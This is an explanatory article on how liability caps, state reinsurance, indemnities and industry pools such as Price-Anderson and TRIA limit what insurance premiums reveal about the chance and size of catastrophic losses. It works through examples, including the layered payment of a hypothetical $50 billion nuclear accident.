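# How government backstops such as Price-Anderson and TRIA affect what insurance premiums reveal about extreme losses

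## Insurance layers and the kinds of government backstop

In an insurance contract, a household or firm pays a fixed premium and the insurer agrees to pay for certain losses if they occur. Because the insurer risks its own money on the price, a premium can also serve as an outside estimate of how dangerous an activity is. Premiums are harder to use this way when losses could be enormous. For a reactor accident or a large terrorist attack, private cover stops at some amount, and above it there is often a government backstop, a legal arrangement under which the state, or the public by default, bears losses above a set amount. Two well-known examples in the United States are the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 for nuclear accidents and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. Some scholars now propose compulsory liability insurance for developers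 of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which raises the same difficulty. In each case, the question is how much the premium can still reveal about the worst losses if the state bears them.

### How insurers divide a large risk

Insurers divide a large risk into layers, bands of loss that each fall to a particular party. Suppose an accident at a chemical firm does $700 million of harm to its neighbours. The firm pays the first $10 million itself. Its liability policy has a limit, the most the insurer will pay, of $300 million, so the policy covers harm between $10 million and $310 million. To avoid bearing all of that loss itself, the insurer keeps the lower $100 million and buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, for the upper $200 million. No insurer covers the remaining $390 million. The firm owes it, but if the firm has only $150 million of assets left,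 its neighbours are not compensated for the last $240 million.

A reinsurance layer runs from its attachment point, which Munich Re's *Reinsurance Glossary* defines as the amount at which reinsurance starts to pay, up to a fixed maximum. In an example from Insurance Business' *The fundamentals of catastrophe reinsurance for US brokers*, a hurricane costs an insurer $200 million, and its reinsurance attaches at $100 million with a limit of $50 million. The reinsurer pays $50 million, and the insurer keeps the first $100 million and the last $50 million. Sometimes the two also share losses within the layer. *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a reinsurer that pays 90 percent of losses between $450 million and $600 million, or at most $135 million, while the insurer bears the other 10 percent.

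*The Market for Catastrophe Risk* (Froot, 2001) found that most insurers had historically bought relatively little reinsurance against large events, though one might expect them to cover their worst years first. The programme of the US insurer USAA, for example, protected it from smaller losses but left it fairly exposed to the largest. This evidence is about 25 years old, and the market may well have changed since, but it is a reason not to assume that private cover would extend to the largest losses without government involvement.

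### What a premium contains

A premium starts with expected claims, the average yearly cost of claims the insurer foresees. A 1 percent yearly chance of a $100 million claim, for example, means expected claims of $1 million a year. The insurer then adds a loading to cover costs, capital, uncertainty and profit. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Ratemaking* (2021) defines a rate as "an estimate of the expected value of future costs", with provisions for expenses, profit and contingencies. The society, a professional body of actuaries, rescinded the statement in December 2020 and reinstated it in May 2021 as a reference for rates under US regulation.

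The case for reading a premium as a risk estimate is that mispricing hurts the insurer. If the price is too low, claims deplete its capital, and if it is too high, customers go to a competitor. Insurers monitor their pricing with the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums earned. Trout (2025), who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers typically aim for 40 to 60 percent. A ratio above 90 percent points to underpricing or unexpectedly heavy claims, and one below 40 percent suggests overpricing. Even a well-judged premium is therefore commonly about twice the expected claims, so estimating the risk from it requires first subtracting the loading, the part of the premium that exceeds expected claims.

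This discipline works well for car accidents, where a year's claims soon show that a price is wrong, but much less well for rare losses. Suppose a disaster has a 1-in-200 chance of happening in any year. An insurer that charges nothing for it has about a 90 percent chance of going twenty years without a claim, and all that time it looks cheaper and better run than its competitors. Competition can make this worse. Trout notes that insurers entering a new market may underprice on purpose, to win customers and to collect claims data before their rivals do.

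The loading can also change while expected losses stay the same. *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance* (Froot and O'Connell, 1999) defines the price of reinsurance as the premium divided by the expected losses it covers, and uses 25 years of contract data from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter to examine why that price jumps after a catastrophe. The disaster may lead people to raise their estimates of the risk, or it may use up reinsurers' capital and make what remains more expensive. The data favoured the capital explanation. In the example above, a shortage of capital could raise the premium from $1.5 million to $3 million while expected claims stayed at $1 million, so the doubling would not mean that the hazard had increased.

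### Who pays above private cover

The chemical firm's missing $390 million is where backstops come in. There are four main arrangements, and they leave the bill with different people.

A liability cap is a statutory maximum on what the responsible party owes its victims. If the law caps the firm's liability at $310 million, the firm and its insurers still pay their full layers, and the firm keeps the $150 million it would otherwise have lost. The neighbours are not compensated for the $390 million of losses above the cap. The government pays nothing unless the legislature votes for relief afterwards, so a cap looks free in the state's accounts.

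Under state reinsurance, such as TRIA, the government agrees to repay insurers part of what they pay out. Suppose the state promises to cover 80 percent of the insurer's claims above $100 million, and this reassures the insurer enough to raise the policy limit to $700 million. The firm again pays $10 million, which leaves $690 million of claims. The insurer pays the first $100 million and a fifth of the other $590 million, a total of $218 million. Taxpayers pay $472 million, though the state may recover some of it later. The neighbours benefit only because the insurer sold the larger policy. If the limit had stayed at $300 million, the state would have reimbursed part of the insurer's claims without making the neighbours any better off.

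Under state indemnity, insurers do not cover the upper layer at all. The government promises the firm that it will pay what the firm owes above its private cover, so in the example taxpayers pay the $390 million. The government may charge a fee for this promise, and the fee could in principle vary with the danger, though for nuclear power it hardly did. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes how the US government set each plant's indemnity fee by multiplying its maximum power output by fixed figures. An operator could therefore lower the fee by designing a smaller reactor, but not by running a reactor more safely.

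An industry pool that pays after the event spreads the loss over competitors. If the law required thirteen chemical firms, including the one at fault, to pay $30 million each whenever one of them had an accident whose losses exceeded its private cover, they would raise $390 million, borne by their shareholders and customers. Each payment is a retrospective premium, which a member owes only if someone in the group suffers a large loss. The pool collects nothing beforehand, so it relies on members still being solvent when payment is due. If the harm exceeds what the pool raises, the victims or the state bear the rest. The US nuclear industry moved in this direction when Congress phased out the government indemnity in favour of greater sharing among operators, according to Trout's 2025 article.

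Actual laws mix these arrangements, and governments have others. The US National Flood Insurance Program, for instance, sells cover directly to property owners.

### Why insurers leave the top to others

A risk is easier to insure the more it resembles those covered by ordinary motor insurance. The usual criteria, which Trout takes from a guide for US insurance regulators, are a large number of similar and independent risks; losses that are accidental and definite in time, place, cause and amount; a calculable chance of loss; and an affordable premium. Trout adds that insurability depends heavily on the insurer's appetite, so the criteria are a matter of degree.

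Catastrophes are hard to insure for several reasons. Houses on one flood plain flood together, so the insurer cannot pay their claims from the premiums of policyholders who had no loss, as it can with car crashes. *Charity Hazard* (Raschky and Weck-Hannemann 2007), drawing on earlier work on natural disasters, puts the losses from a single big event at 10 to 100 times an insurer's annual premiums for the line. To sell such cover, the insurer must raise or hold a great deal of capital that goes unused in most years, and tax and accounting rules make it hard to build up reserves from past profits. When a loss is both novel and catastrophic, the insurer also cannot learn the risk by writing a few policies and watching the results, so it typically leaves the market, as Trout says of the early nuclear industry and of terrorism cover after 2001.

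Governments fill the gap partly because affordable cover lets an industry operate that might otherwise stop, and partly because a formal scheme can bring in private money before a disaster and so reduce what the treasury eventually pays. Both reasons stem from a credibility problem, which Trout explains in the 2024 paper. A government cannot convincingly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a critical sector collapse, so it is exposed even without a statute.

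### Why firms may not want the cover

Insurers limit the supply of coverage, but buyers also have reasons not to purchase it. A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages for which it could be liable, so the part it cannot pay does not deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gave the idea its standard form. Someone with $30,000 of assets treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000, because they can lose only $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and take too few precautions in running it.

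The same reasoning reduces the demand for insurance. Let y be the injurer's assets, L the larger harm it might cause, and p the chance of an accident. In Shavell's model the insurer charges only the expected claim, so full cover costs pL and leaves the injurer with y − pL whether or not an accident happens. Without cover, the injurer keeps y if there is no accident and loses everything if there is, for an average of y − py. Since y is smaller than L, going uninsured is better on average. With a 1 percent chance of an accident in the $30,000 example, the injurer expects to end up with $29,700 without insurance and $29,000 with it. The $700 difference is the expected value of the $70,000 loss that the victim would bear if the injurer were uninsured. A risk-neutral injurer therefore buys no insurance, even at a price with no loading. A risk-averse injurer buys full cover if its assets are above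 some critical level and none if they are below it.

For a big company this matters only for the largest losses, since its assets are ample for ordinary accidents. Those are also the losses a premium would have to cover to be informative about catastrophes. However, a firm's owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets in bankruptcy, and Trout discusses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which this can lead a firm to take more care than is efficient when liability is the main threat to its survival. Compulsory insurance deals with the missing demand directly, but it does not guarantee safer behaviour. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concluded that such requirements tend to improve incentives where insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken them where insurers cannot.

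Expecting relief has a similar effect on people who could pay. Charity hazard is the tendency to skip insurance and other precautions because of expected relief from the government or donors. Raschky and Weck-Hannemann call such relief a "premium-free insurance". After the 2002 floods, the German authorities paid about half a billion euros in emergency aid, and Austria paid a similar sum. Take-up of voluntary flood cover was about 10 percent in some European countries. Low take-up alone is weak evidence of charity hazard, since people also skip insurance because they think a flood will not happen to them or because shopping for a policy is a nuisance. *An experimental study of charity hazard* (2019) provides better evidence. In its experiment, government compensation reduced demand for flood insurance whether the compensation was certain or only possible.

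Trout also uses "backstop" for the bailout that some companies count on. In Trout's view, an explicit backstop can be better than a vague expectation of one, because the state can make private cover a condition of its help. Trout credits both Price-Anderson and TRIA with drawing more private insurance into their markets. The drawback is that the price of the state's own layer does not vary with the risk in either programme.

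This makes it hard to say how a backstop changes the information in premiums. Perhaps insurers would have sold cover for extreme losses at informative prices, and the state's cheap or free promise drove them out. Or perhaps they had already left, firms with little to lose would not have paid them to come back, and the state took over a layer that had no price. Either way the top layer has no private premium, so the two cases can look identical from outside, but they have opposite implications for the design of a new scheme.

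## What a premium for capped cover can and cannot reveal

An insurer that promises to pay up to a limit has to estimate losses only up to that limit, because it pays the same amount however far losses exceed it.

To see what this does to the premium, let p again be the yearly chance of an accident, and let L now stand for the limit. Let S(x) be the chance that an accident, once it has happened, costs more than x. Then p × S(x) is the exceedance probability, the chance that a loss in a year is larger than x. Now cut the cover into layers one dollar thick. The insurer pays the dollar just above x only if the loss is larger than x, so on average that dollar costs it p × S(x) a year. Adding up the dollars from zero to the limit gives:

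expected claims = p × ∫₀ᴸ S(x) dx

*Premium Calculation by Transforming the Layer Premium Density* (Wang, 1996) uses this slicing to price layers of any width. *On the Theory of Increased Limits and Excess of Loss Pricing* (Miccolis) gets the same quantity by multiplying the frequency of accidents by their average cost, counting each loss only up to the limit. The version here ignores the tiny chance of two accidents in one year.

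The formula does not depend on S(x) above L, so two risks that agree below the limit have the same expected claims, however much they differ above it. The insurer also has no reason to load them differently, because its possible payouts are the same for both.

### Two worlds with one premium

Suppose an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and always costs at least $100 million. Above that amount, S(x) = 100/x, with x in millions of dollars, so half of all accidents cost more than $200 million and a fifth reach $500 million. The policy limit is $500 million. The first $100 million of cover adds $100 million to the integral, and the part from $100 million to $500 million adds 100 × ln 5, or $161 million. The insurer therefore pays $261 million per accident on average, so expected claims are about $0.26 million a year.

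In world A, no loss exceeds $500 million, so the fifth of accidents that reach the limit all cause losses of exactly $500 million. In world B, the same loss curve continues to $500 billion. This adds 100 × ln 1,000, or $691 million per accident, which is about $0.69 million a year. The premium is the same in both worlds, although expected losses in world B are $0.95 million a year, more than three and a half times the expected insured loss of $0.26 million.

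Each tenfold range of loss sizes on this curve adds $0.23 million a year to the expected loss. Losses between $50 billion and $500 billion therefore add as much as losses between $500 million and $5 billion, though they are a hundred times rarer. If the curve had no upper end, the expected loss would be infinite, but the insurer would still expect to pay $0.26 million a year because its cover is capped.

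### What the top of the cover reveals

The premium does contain information about the chance of a loss near the point where cover stops. Expected claims on the last $10 million of the policy, the layer from $490 million to $500 million, are about $2,020 a year. The layer's rate on line, which is its annual premium divided by its limit, would therefore be 0.0202 percent without loading, or 1 in 4,950. That falls between the true chance of a loss above $490 million, 1 in 4,900, and above $500 million, 1 in 5,000. Reinsurers sometimes quote the reciprocal of the rate on line. Under the "payback" method, as the Singapore Reinsurers' Association defines it, a layer expected to suffer a total loss once in five years costs a fifth of its limit, before expenses and profit.

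An outsider could estimate the chance of a loss above $500 million from the difference between the premiums for a $490 million and a $500 million limit, without a separate price for the top layer. This works because, as Miccolis showed, the rate at which expected claims rise with the limit gives the chance of a loss above it. That chance is also an upper bound on the chance of anything worse, such as a $5 billion accident. But it does not show how large the losses above $500 million would be. Accidents that reach $500 million cost another $3.45 billion on average in world B and nothing more in world A.

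Because of loading, the rate on line is at best an upper bound on the chance of a loss. If the insurer charges twice its expected claims, the top layer costs $4,040 and an outsider would infer a chance of about 1 in 2,475, double the true one. High layers usually carry a much larger loading relative to expected claims. *Reinsurance Pricing* (2006), a practical guide by British actuaries, shows why with an example of a layer that has a 1 percent chance of a loss. The reinsurer holds capital equal to 75 percent of the limit and wants a 12 percent return on it, or 9 percent of the limit. Adding the expected loss gives a rate on line of 10 percent. On the same assumptions, the layer below $500 million would cost 9.02 percent, and a layer half as risky would cost 9.01 percent. An outsider could conclude only that the chance of a loss is below about 1 in 11. The guide describes this arithmetic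 as crude and adds that underwriters often impose a minimum rate without any calculation.

Market prices follow a similar pattern. A catastrophe bond pays investors a spread, which is interest above the ordinary rate, for the risk of losing their money if a specified disaster happens. The spread corresponds to a rate on line. In *An Analysis of the Market Price of Cat Bonds*, Bodoff and Gan (2013) fitted a straight line to the issue prices of bonds covering US wind damage from 1998 to 2008, and found a spread of 3.33 percent plus 2.40 times the expected loss. Extending that line to the 0.02 percent risk in the example gives a spread of about 3.38 percent, or about 170 times the expected loss. The extension goes well outside the range such bonds normally cover, so the multiple is only a rough guide. Halving the risk would lower the spread by 0.024 percentage points, much less than the 0.45-point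 standard error on the 3.33 percent, so an outsider could learn almost nothing from such a price about whether the risk was 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 10,000.

Anyone who knew the rule an insurer used to set the loading could remove it. Wang proposes a rule that raises each exceedance probability to a power slightly below one, so the loading grows steadily as losses become rarer. With the power that makes a one-in-four loss cost 30 percent more than its expected claims, the 1-in-5,000 layer costs five times its expected claims, a rate on line of 0.1 percent. Someone who knew the rule but misjudged the power a little would estimate the chance of loss at between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 7,900, which is a good estimate for such a rare event. But the capital calculation above gives the same layer a rate on line of 9 percent, so most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which rule the insurer used.

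Loadings also change over time. At the end of June 2026, catastrophe bonds yielded 5.98 percent above the return on their collateral, against a modelled expected loss of 2.31 percent, according to an investment manager's figures in Artemis' *Cat bond yields indicate pricing normalisation rather than a structural shift* (2026). The yield had fallen by about a fifth in a year, which the manager attributed to prices returning to normal after a period of exceptionally high spreads. Using another firm's figures, Artemis (2026) put the ratio of this yield to expected loss at 2.29 in late March and described it as near a historic low. Even at that level, cover cost more than twice the modelled losses.

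The upper bound can fail when the insurer undercharges. *Reinsurance Pricing* notes that brokers tend to make reinsurers take unattractive layers along with attractive ones, so one layer may subsidise another. Liability rates can also be inconsistent. Miccolis examined a table very similar to one that American insurers used until 1975, in which cover between $750,000 and $1 million cost 50% more per dollar than cover between $400,000 and $500,000. Taken literally, these rates would mean that more accidents reached the higher band than the lower one, which is impossible. Miccolis acknowledged that a higher limit might itself attract larger lawsuits and awards, in which case S(x) partly depends on how much cover the defendant has bought.

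### Truncation, dilution and deferral

Backstops weaken the link between premiums and tail risk (the chance and size of rare losses far larger than ordinary ones) in three ways. Truncation means that information is lost because private cover stops at a limit or cap, as in the two worlds above. Dilution means that the link is weaker because the private insurer keeps only a fraction of each large loss. Deferral means that there is no price beforehand because the money is collected only after a loss. The arrangements in the table differ only in who pays above $500 million, and the amounts are expected yearly claims before loading.

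| Arrangement above $500 million | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays everything | $0.26 million | $0.95 million |
| Truncation: the insurer pays nothing | $0.26 million | $0.26 million |
| Dilution: the insurer pays 20 percent | $0.26 million | $0.40 million |
| Deferral: a pool pays after the accident | $0.26 million | $0.26 million, plus later calls averaging $0.69 million a year |

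When cover is capped, an outsider can recover at most the chance of losses reaching the limit, with the insurer's loading included. Anything more comes from extending a curve. *Pricing Catastrophe Excess of Loss Reinsurance using Market Curves* (2013) describes a method known in the London market that fits a power curve through the midpoints of layers with known prices. Fitted to the example, this curve would put $0.69 million a year above the limit in both worlds, which is right for B but entirely wrong for A.

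The curve used to extrapolate premiums to higher layers can matter more than the prices it starts from. *Reinsurance Pricing* gives an illustrative marine rule in which each £10 million layer costs 80 percent of the one below. If the first layer costs £100,000 and the second £80,000, the fiftieth layer, from £490 million to £500 million, costs about £1.80 under this rule. A power curve through the same two prices gives about £39,000. Nobody would use either curve for a layer so far up, but both fit the first two prices exactly.

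A premium contains more information about extreme losses when the insurer's share of them is diluted than when it is capped. If the insurer keeps 20 percent of losses above $500 million (the share TRIA leaves with insurers above their deductibles) and quotes a price for that share, multiplying the price by five gives an estimate of the price for covering all of those losses. According to *Reinsurance Pricing*, a part share of a layer should in theory cost the same rate as the whole, though reinsurers may offer a slightly better rate to a customer who keeps some of the risk. Multiplying by five also multiplies the loading and any error in it.

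If the insurer quotes a single premium for everything, extreme losses are much harder to infer from it. With loss ratios between 40 and 60 percent, the usual target that Trout reports, the premium would be $0.43 million to $0.65 million in world A and $0.67 million to $1.00 million in world B, so the ranges almost touch. If the curve stopped at $5 billion, the premium would be $0.51 million to $0.77 million, which overlaps both. In practice the insurer would also set a limit, since a fifth of $500 billion is $100 billion and no insurer could promise that. The premium would then leave out the part of any loss above the limit, instead of diluting it.

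When firms pay for excess losses only after an accident, they still bear the cost, but nobody quotes a price for it. Suppose a hundred firms run identical plants in world B and agree to split any loss above $500 million equally. Each firm should expect to pay $0.69 million a year, the same as if it insured its own excess losses at a price with no loading. But the pool would collect money only about once in fifty years, and there is a two-in-three chance that it would collect nothing for twenty years. Each call would show how large one accident was, but very little about how likely the next one is. Even a careful firm's own reserves would reflect the average risk of the hundred plants, because it pays only a hundredth of the excess from its own accidents.

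Private contracts that adjust the premium after losses avoid some of this. *Reinsurance Pricing* describes a contract with a provisional rate of 10 percent. The rate is later adjusted to 120 percent of what the reinsurer has paid out, with a minimum of 4 percent and a maximum of 20 percent. The reinsurer still bears any losses beyond what the maximum rate covers, so it must price them at the start. A pool can have such a price only if someone offers to insure its members against the calls.

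### When private cover had already stopped

None of this explains why cover stops at $500 million. A statute may set the limit, but the firm may also have chosen it, since Shavell showed that a firm with limited assets has little reason to buy cover far beyond them. For a firm with $500 million of assets in world B, full cover would cost $0.95 million a year before loading, and 73 percent of that would pay for harm exceeding the firm's assets.

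The firm's interest in more cover declines gradually, because a policy that stops at $500 million still leaves its own assets exposed to a $700 million accident. With $500 million of cover, another dollar protects the firm itself in half of the accidents that would use it. In the other half the firm is bankrupt anyway, and the dollar goes to the victims. The share of accidents in which the extra dollar protects the firm falls to one in eleven with $5 billion of cover, and to about one in a hundred with $50 billion. At a price of twice expected claims, the firm would pay $22 for each dollar of its own expected loss that it removed by buying cover just above $5 billion.

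The form of liability also affects how much premiums can reveal. In Shavell's model, injurers who are liable only if they were careless buy no insurance, because they can avoid liability by taking due care. Risk-averse injurers might still buy some if they are unsure what a court would decide. Under a negligence rule, there might be few premiums to observe, even for moderate losses.

Insurers also restrict cover themselves. Some reinsurers will not write unlimited cover at any price, and policies often exclude particular causes of loss. Trout says they typically exclude catastrophic risks from AI. An exclusion removes information about losses below the limit as well as above it. If a quarter of the accidents in the example came from an excluded cause, expected claims would fall from $0.26 million to $0.20 million a year, and an outsider who overlooked the exclusion would conclude that the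 plant was safer than it is.

The effect of a statute therefore depends on where private cover would have ended without it. Suppose that in world B it would have ended at $500 million. A statute that caps liability at $500 million or more then removes no information from the premium, because the $0.69 million of expected losses above the limit would have had no price anyway. Now suppose that firms would have bought, and insurers would have sold, $5 billion of cover. A $500 million cap then removes the price of $0.23 million a year of expected losses, while the other $0.46 million would have had no price either way. The cap also removes more useful information, the price of cover near $5 billion, from which an outsider could have estimated the chance of an accident that large.

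It is hard to know how much private cover firms would have bought without the statute. Limits that firms bought before it, or that similar firms buy in places without one, are reasonable evidence. If firms under a cap choose to buy less cover than it allows, the cap is probably not what limits them. Anyone who infers accident risk from nuclear premiums also has to establish how much cover firms would have bought without the law before attributing what the premiums leave out to it.

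A cap can make premiums more informative if it comes with compulsory insurance. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that a firm's solvency already limits its liability in practice, so a cap well above its assets, with a duty to insure up to the cap, is better than no cap. In the example, a firm that would have bought $500 million of cover might have to buy $5 billion. Its premium would reflect another $0.23 million a year of expected losses, if insurers were willing to sell that much cover.

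A backstop may increase that willingness. Trout argues that a cap, combined with a rule making one party solely liable, keeps premiums affordable and lets insurers commit more capacity. The argument is mainly theoretical, with nuclear power as its precedent. Suppose insurers would sell only $100 million of cover without a backstop but $500 million with one. Every accident in the example costs at least $100 million, so the premium for the smaller policy shows how often accidents happen but not how severe they are. The larger policy raises expected claims from $0.10 million to $0.26 million a year, and the premium for its top layer shows, subject to loading, that a fifth of accidents reach $500 million.

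The gain is smaller if insurers enter only because the state pays most of the loss. With the state paying 80 percent above $100 million, the extra cover adds about $32,000 a year to the insurer's expected claims. If the insurer priced the new layer separately, its premium would still reveal the chance of a $500 million accident. But with so little money at stake, it might well just add a flat percentage to its old premium, which would reveal nothing new.

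## How the Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of a nuclear accident

The Price-Anderson Act combines private insurance, payments that reactor owners make after an accident, and a liability cap. The amounts here come from the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, last revised in July 2025 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors. They match the figures in the regulations in force in August 2026.

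### The layers in order of payment

The owner of a large reactor must hold $500 million of liability insurance for each site, regardless of how many reactors the site has. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US insurance companies. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* (2024), which argues for the Act, the pool's members keep about two-thirds of each policy and pass the rest to reinsurers and to a mutual insurer that the nuclear utilities own.

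The NRC raised the limit from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024. It did not ask for public comment because the Act gives it no discretion over the amount. Large reactors must carry as much private cover as insurers will sell on reasonable terms, so $500 million is the most insurers will sell on those terms, not an amount Congress chose. *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors* (Rispoli, 2026), written by an insurance broker, describes nuclear cover as "capacity constrained". Other policies don't reveal a price for the risk either. Because the Act covers nuclear accidents, all other US property and liability policies exclude them, so a family living beside a reactor pays no premium that reflects the danger.

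If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally through the retrospective premiums described earlier. *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, limits these premiums to $158,026,000 per reactor. If a court finds that claims may exceed the private policy and these premiums combined, each reactor's owner owes up to 5 percent more, or about $7.9 million. The NRC counts 95 reactors in the pool, so the shared payments, including the extra 5 percent, can reach $15.76 billion. The private policy brings the total to $16.26 billion.

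An owner pays at most $24,714,000 per reactor in any one year, so collecting the full amount would take seven calendar years. Owners must show every year that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit or a certified cash flow statement. If an owner fails to pay, the NRC can pay instead and take a lien on the owner's property, so the federal government carries some credit risk on these payments. No accident has yet triggered the shared payments.

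The Act caps liability at $16.26 billion. If damages exceed that, the NRC says, Congress is committed to determining whether victims need more disaster relief. The American Nuclear Society describes a stronger obligation, saying Congress is directed to take whatever action is necessary to protect the public, including spending money. Neither source says Congress has promised a specific amount.

The cap also protects the plant's designers, builders and suppliers, who share the owner's cover. Claimants can claim directly from the owner without working out whose mistake caused the accident. Lawyers call this channelling, and it is one of the principles Tran (2026) considers for harm from AI in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*.

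### An accident that costs $50 billion

Suppose an accident at a large reactor does $50 billion of damage outside the plant. This is severe but plausible. Estimates that the NRC compiled in 2021 from reactor owners' own risk analyses put off-site economic costs between $6.05 billion and $56.8 billion, according to the American Nuclear Society. The 2011 Fukushima accident did more than $200 billion of damage.

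| Who pays | Amount | Share | Price before the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers and reinsurers | $500 million | 1.0% | A yearly premium, truncated at $500 million |
| Owner of the damaged reactor | $166 million | 0.3% | None, because payment is deferred |
| Owners of the other 94 reactors | $15.60 billion | 31.2% | None, because payment is deferred |
| Victims, or taxpayers if Congress votes relief | $33.74 billion | 67.5% | None |

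Only one percent of the loss falls in an insurance layer that has a price, and that price can show at most how likely losses from an accident are to reach $500 million.

Owners bear real costs in the shared layer, but their maximum payment doesn't depend on how safely they run their plants. The pool also includes Unit 1 at San Onofre in California, which closed in 1992. Payments vary a little with the size of the accident, and one costing $6.05 billion would require about $58 million from each reactor, but owners pay only after the loss has happened.

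Liability therefore gives a plant's owner little financial reason to reduce the risk of a very large accident. A safety improvement that removes a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of the $50 billion accident would avoid $500,000 a year in expected harm. It would reduce the private insurers' expected claims by $5,000 a year and the owner's expected shared payment by about $1,700. Even if the insurers passed on their whole saving, the owner would gain about $6,700 a year, or 1.3 percent of the benefit. The other owners would gain about $156,000, and the victims or taxpayers about $337,000.

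Owners also have reasons besides liability to prevent accidents. A serious accident would destroy the reactor and the income from it, and the NRC sets safety rules and can shut a plant that breaks them. The owner must also hold at least $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilise and clean up the site, a requirement the NRC added after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. But the owner would lose its reactor whether the damage outside the site came to $1 billion or $50 billion, so these losses give it little reason to care about the difference.

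### How the scheme developed

In 1957 the federal government provided roughly the layer of coverage that the shared payments provide now. Private insurers could offer only $60 million per reactor, and the Act added a federal indemnity of $500 million, for a liability cap of $560 million. The Act charged owners $30 a year for the indemnity for each megawatt of thermal capacity (the heat a reactor can produce). The owner of a 3,000-megawatt thermal reactor, a common size by the 1970s, therefore paid $90,000 a year.

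That is a rate on line of 0.018 percent, which for an ordinary insurance layer would suggest a chance of loss of at most about 1 in 5,600 a year. This rate is not evidence of the chance of loss, because Congress set it by law and nobody lost money if it was wrong.

Congress began replacing the federal indemnity in 1975. It made the operator of each large reactor liable for up to $5 million after any accident that exhausted private cover. The federal share shrank as new reactors joined and private insurers offered more cover. By 1982 there were 80 reactors, so operators could owe up to $400 million in total. Together with $160 million of private cover, this reached the old $560 million, and the federal layer disappeared for large plants.

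The cap then stopped being a fixed sum. It now rises or falls by about $166 million whenever a large reactor joins or leaves the pool, though a closure does not reduce the cost of an accident elsewhere. Congress and the NRC have also raised the maximum payment per reactor, but not because of new estimates of accident risk. Congress raised it from $5 million to $63 million in 1988, and the NRC has since adjusted it for inflation every five years. *Increase in liability premiums for US nuclear plants*, in Liability Risk and Insurance, reports that the maximum went from $83.9 million to $95.8 million in 2005, when Congress set a new base.

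Congress has renewed the Act several times, most recently in the Further Consolidated Appropriations Act of March 2024, which extended it by 40 years to the end of 2065. The extension is sometimes misattributed to the ADVANCE Act, a reactor licensing law enacted in July 2024. The expiry date matters for reactors licensed after it, since those licensed earlier keep their cover.

### Small reactors and the rules of 2026

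The old federal indemnity survives for reactors below 100 megawatts of electrical output. A reactor of this kind needs far less private cover, and the government indemnifies its owner for up to $500 million above it. (The government also indemnifies contractors at the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, for up to $16.6 billion.)

For most small power reactors, the regulations set the private coverage an owner must hold at $185 per thermal kilowatt, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 that depends on how many people live nearby, with a minimum of $4.5 million and a maximum of $74 million. For a reactor producing 20 thermal megawatts in a thinly populated area, the formula gives $3.7 million, so the owner must hold the $4.5 million minimum. Taxpayers are responsible for losses above that amount through a federal indemnity, for which the owner would pay $600 a year at the 1957 rate.

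The population factor ties the required cover to the number of people an accident could harm, but not to the chance of an accident. It affects how much insurance an owner buys, not the price per dollar of cover. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* argues that power capacity is an imperfect proxy for hazard and that fuel mass may sometimes be a better one, since it is more closely related to how much radioactive material could escape.

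The owner of a reactor just under 100 megawatts needs at most $74 million of private cover and owes nothing for accidents elsewhere. At 100 megawatts, the owner needs $500 million of cover and joins the pool, with the same maximum payment as the owner of a reactor ten times as large. Under an exception for modular plants, reactors of between 100 and 300 megawatts on one site count as a single reactor if they total no more than 1,300 megawatts. Before the surcharge, the owner of four 300-megawatt units could therefore owe $158 million after an accident if the units share a site, but $632 million if they are on separate sites.

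Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* describes Part 53, a new licensing route that the NRC published in March 2026. The NRC extended the existing insurance requirements to reactors on this route without changing the amounts. In May the agency proposed a faster route, Part 57, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). The NRC's chairman said Part 57 was meant for reactors of 100 megawatts or less, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework*. A presidential order requires a final version by November 23, 2026.

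Part 57 could make the federal indemnity much more important. The NRC's draft analysis assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years, and most of their reactors would fall in the class where the government takes over after a few million dollars. The potential losses may be small. To qualify, a design must keep the dose to anyone outside the controlled area during an accident below 1 rem, about three years of natural background radiation. The R Street Institute's *R Sheet On Price-Anderson* argues that insurance law should take account of smaller and safer designs. If accidents in such designs are that mild, private insurers might be able to cover them almost entirely, and premiums would then reveal much about the whole risk. But owners have little reason to buy that cover while the government provides it for next to nothing.

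### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics see the cap as a subsidy that nobody charges reactor owners for. In the $50 billion example, the owner of the damaged reactor owes nothing towards the last $33.74 billion. People living near the plant bear the risk of that loss every year it runs and are paid nothing for it. The next section covers estimates of the subsidy's value.

Supporters reply that the public benefits in exchange, because money is available at once, a single court hears the cases, and victims do not have to prove fault. Their best evidence is Three Mile Island, where insurers' representatives arrived the day after the accident and had advanced money to 2,400 people within a week. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. All of it came from the $140 million private layer of the time, so the case shows that the scheme handles a modest accident well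 but is weak evidence about a huge one. The promise on fault is also limited. Since 1966 owners have had to give up defences such as having taken due care, but only after an accident that the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and it decided that Three Mile Island was not one.

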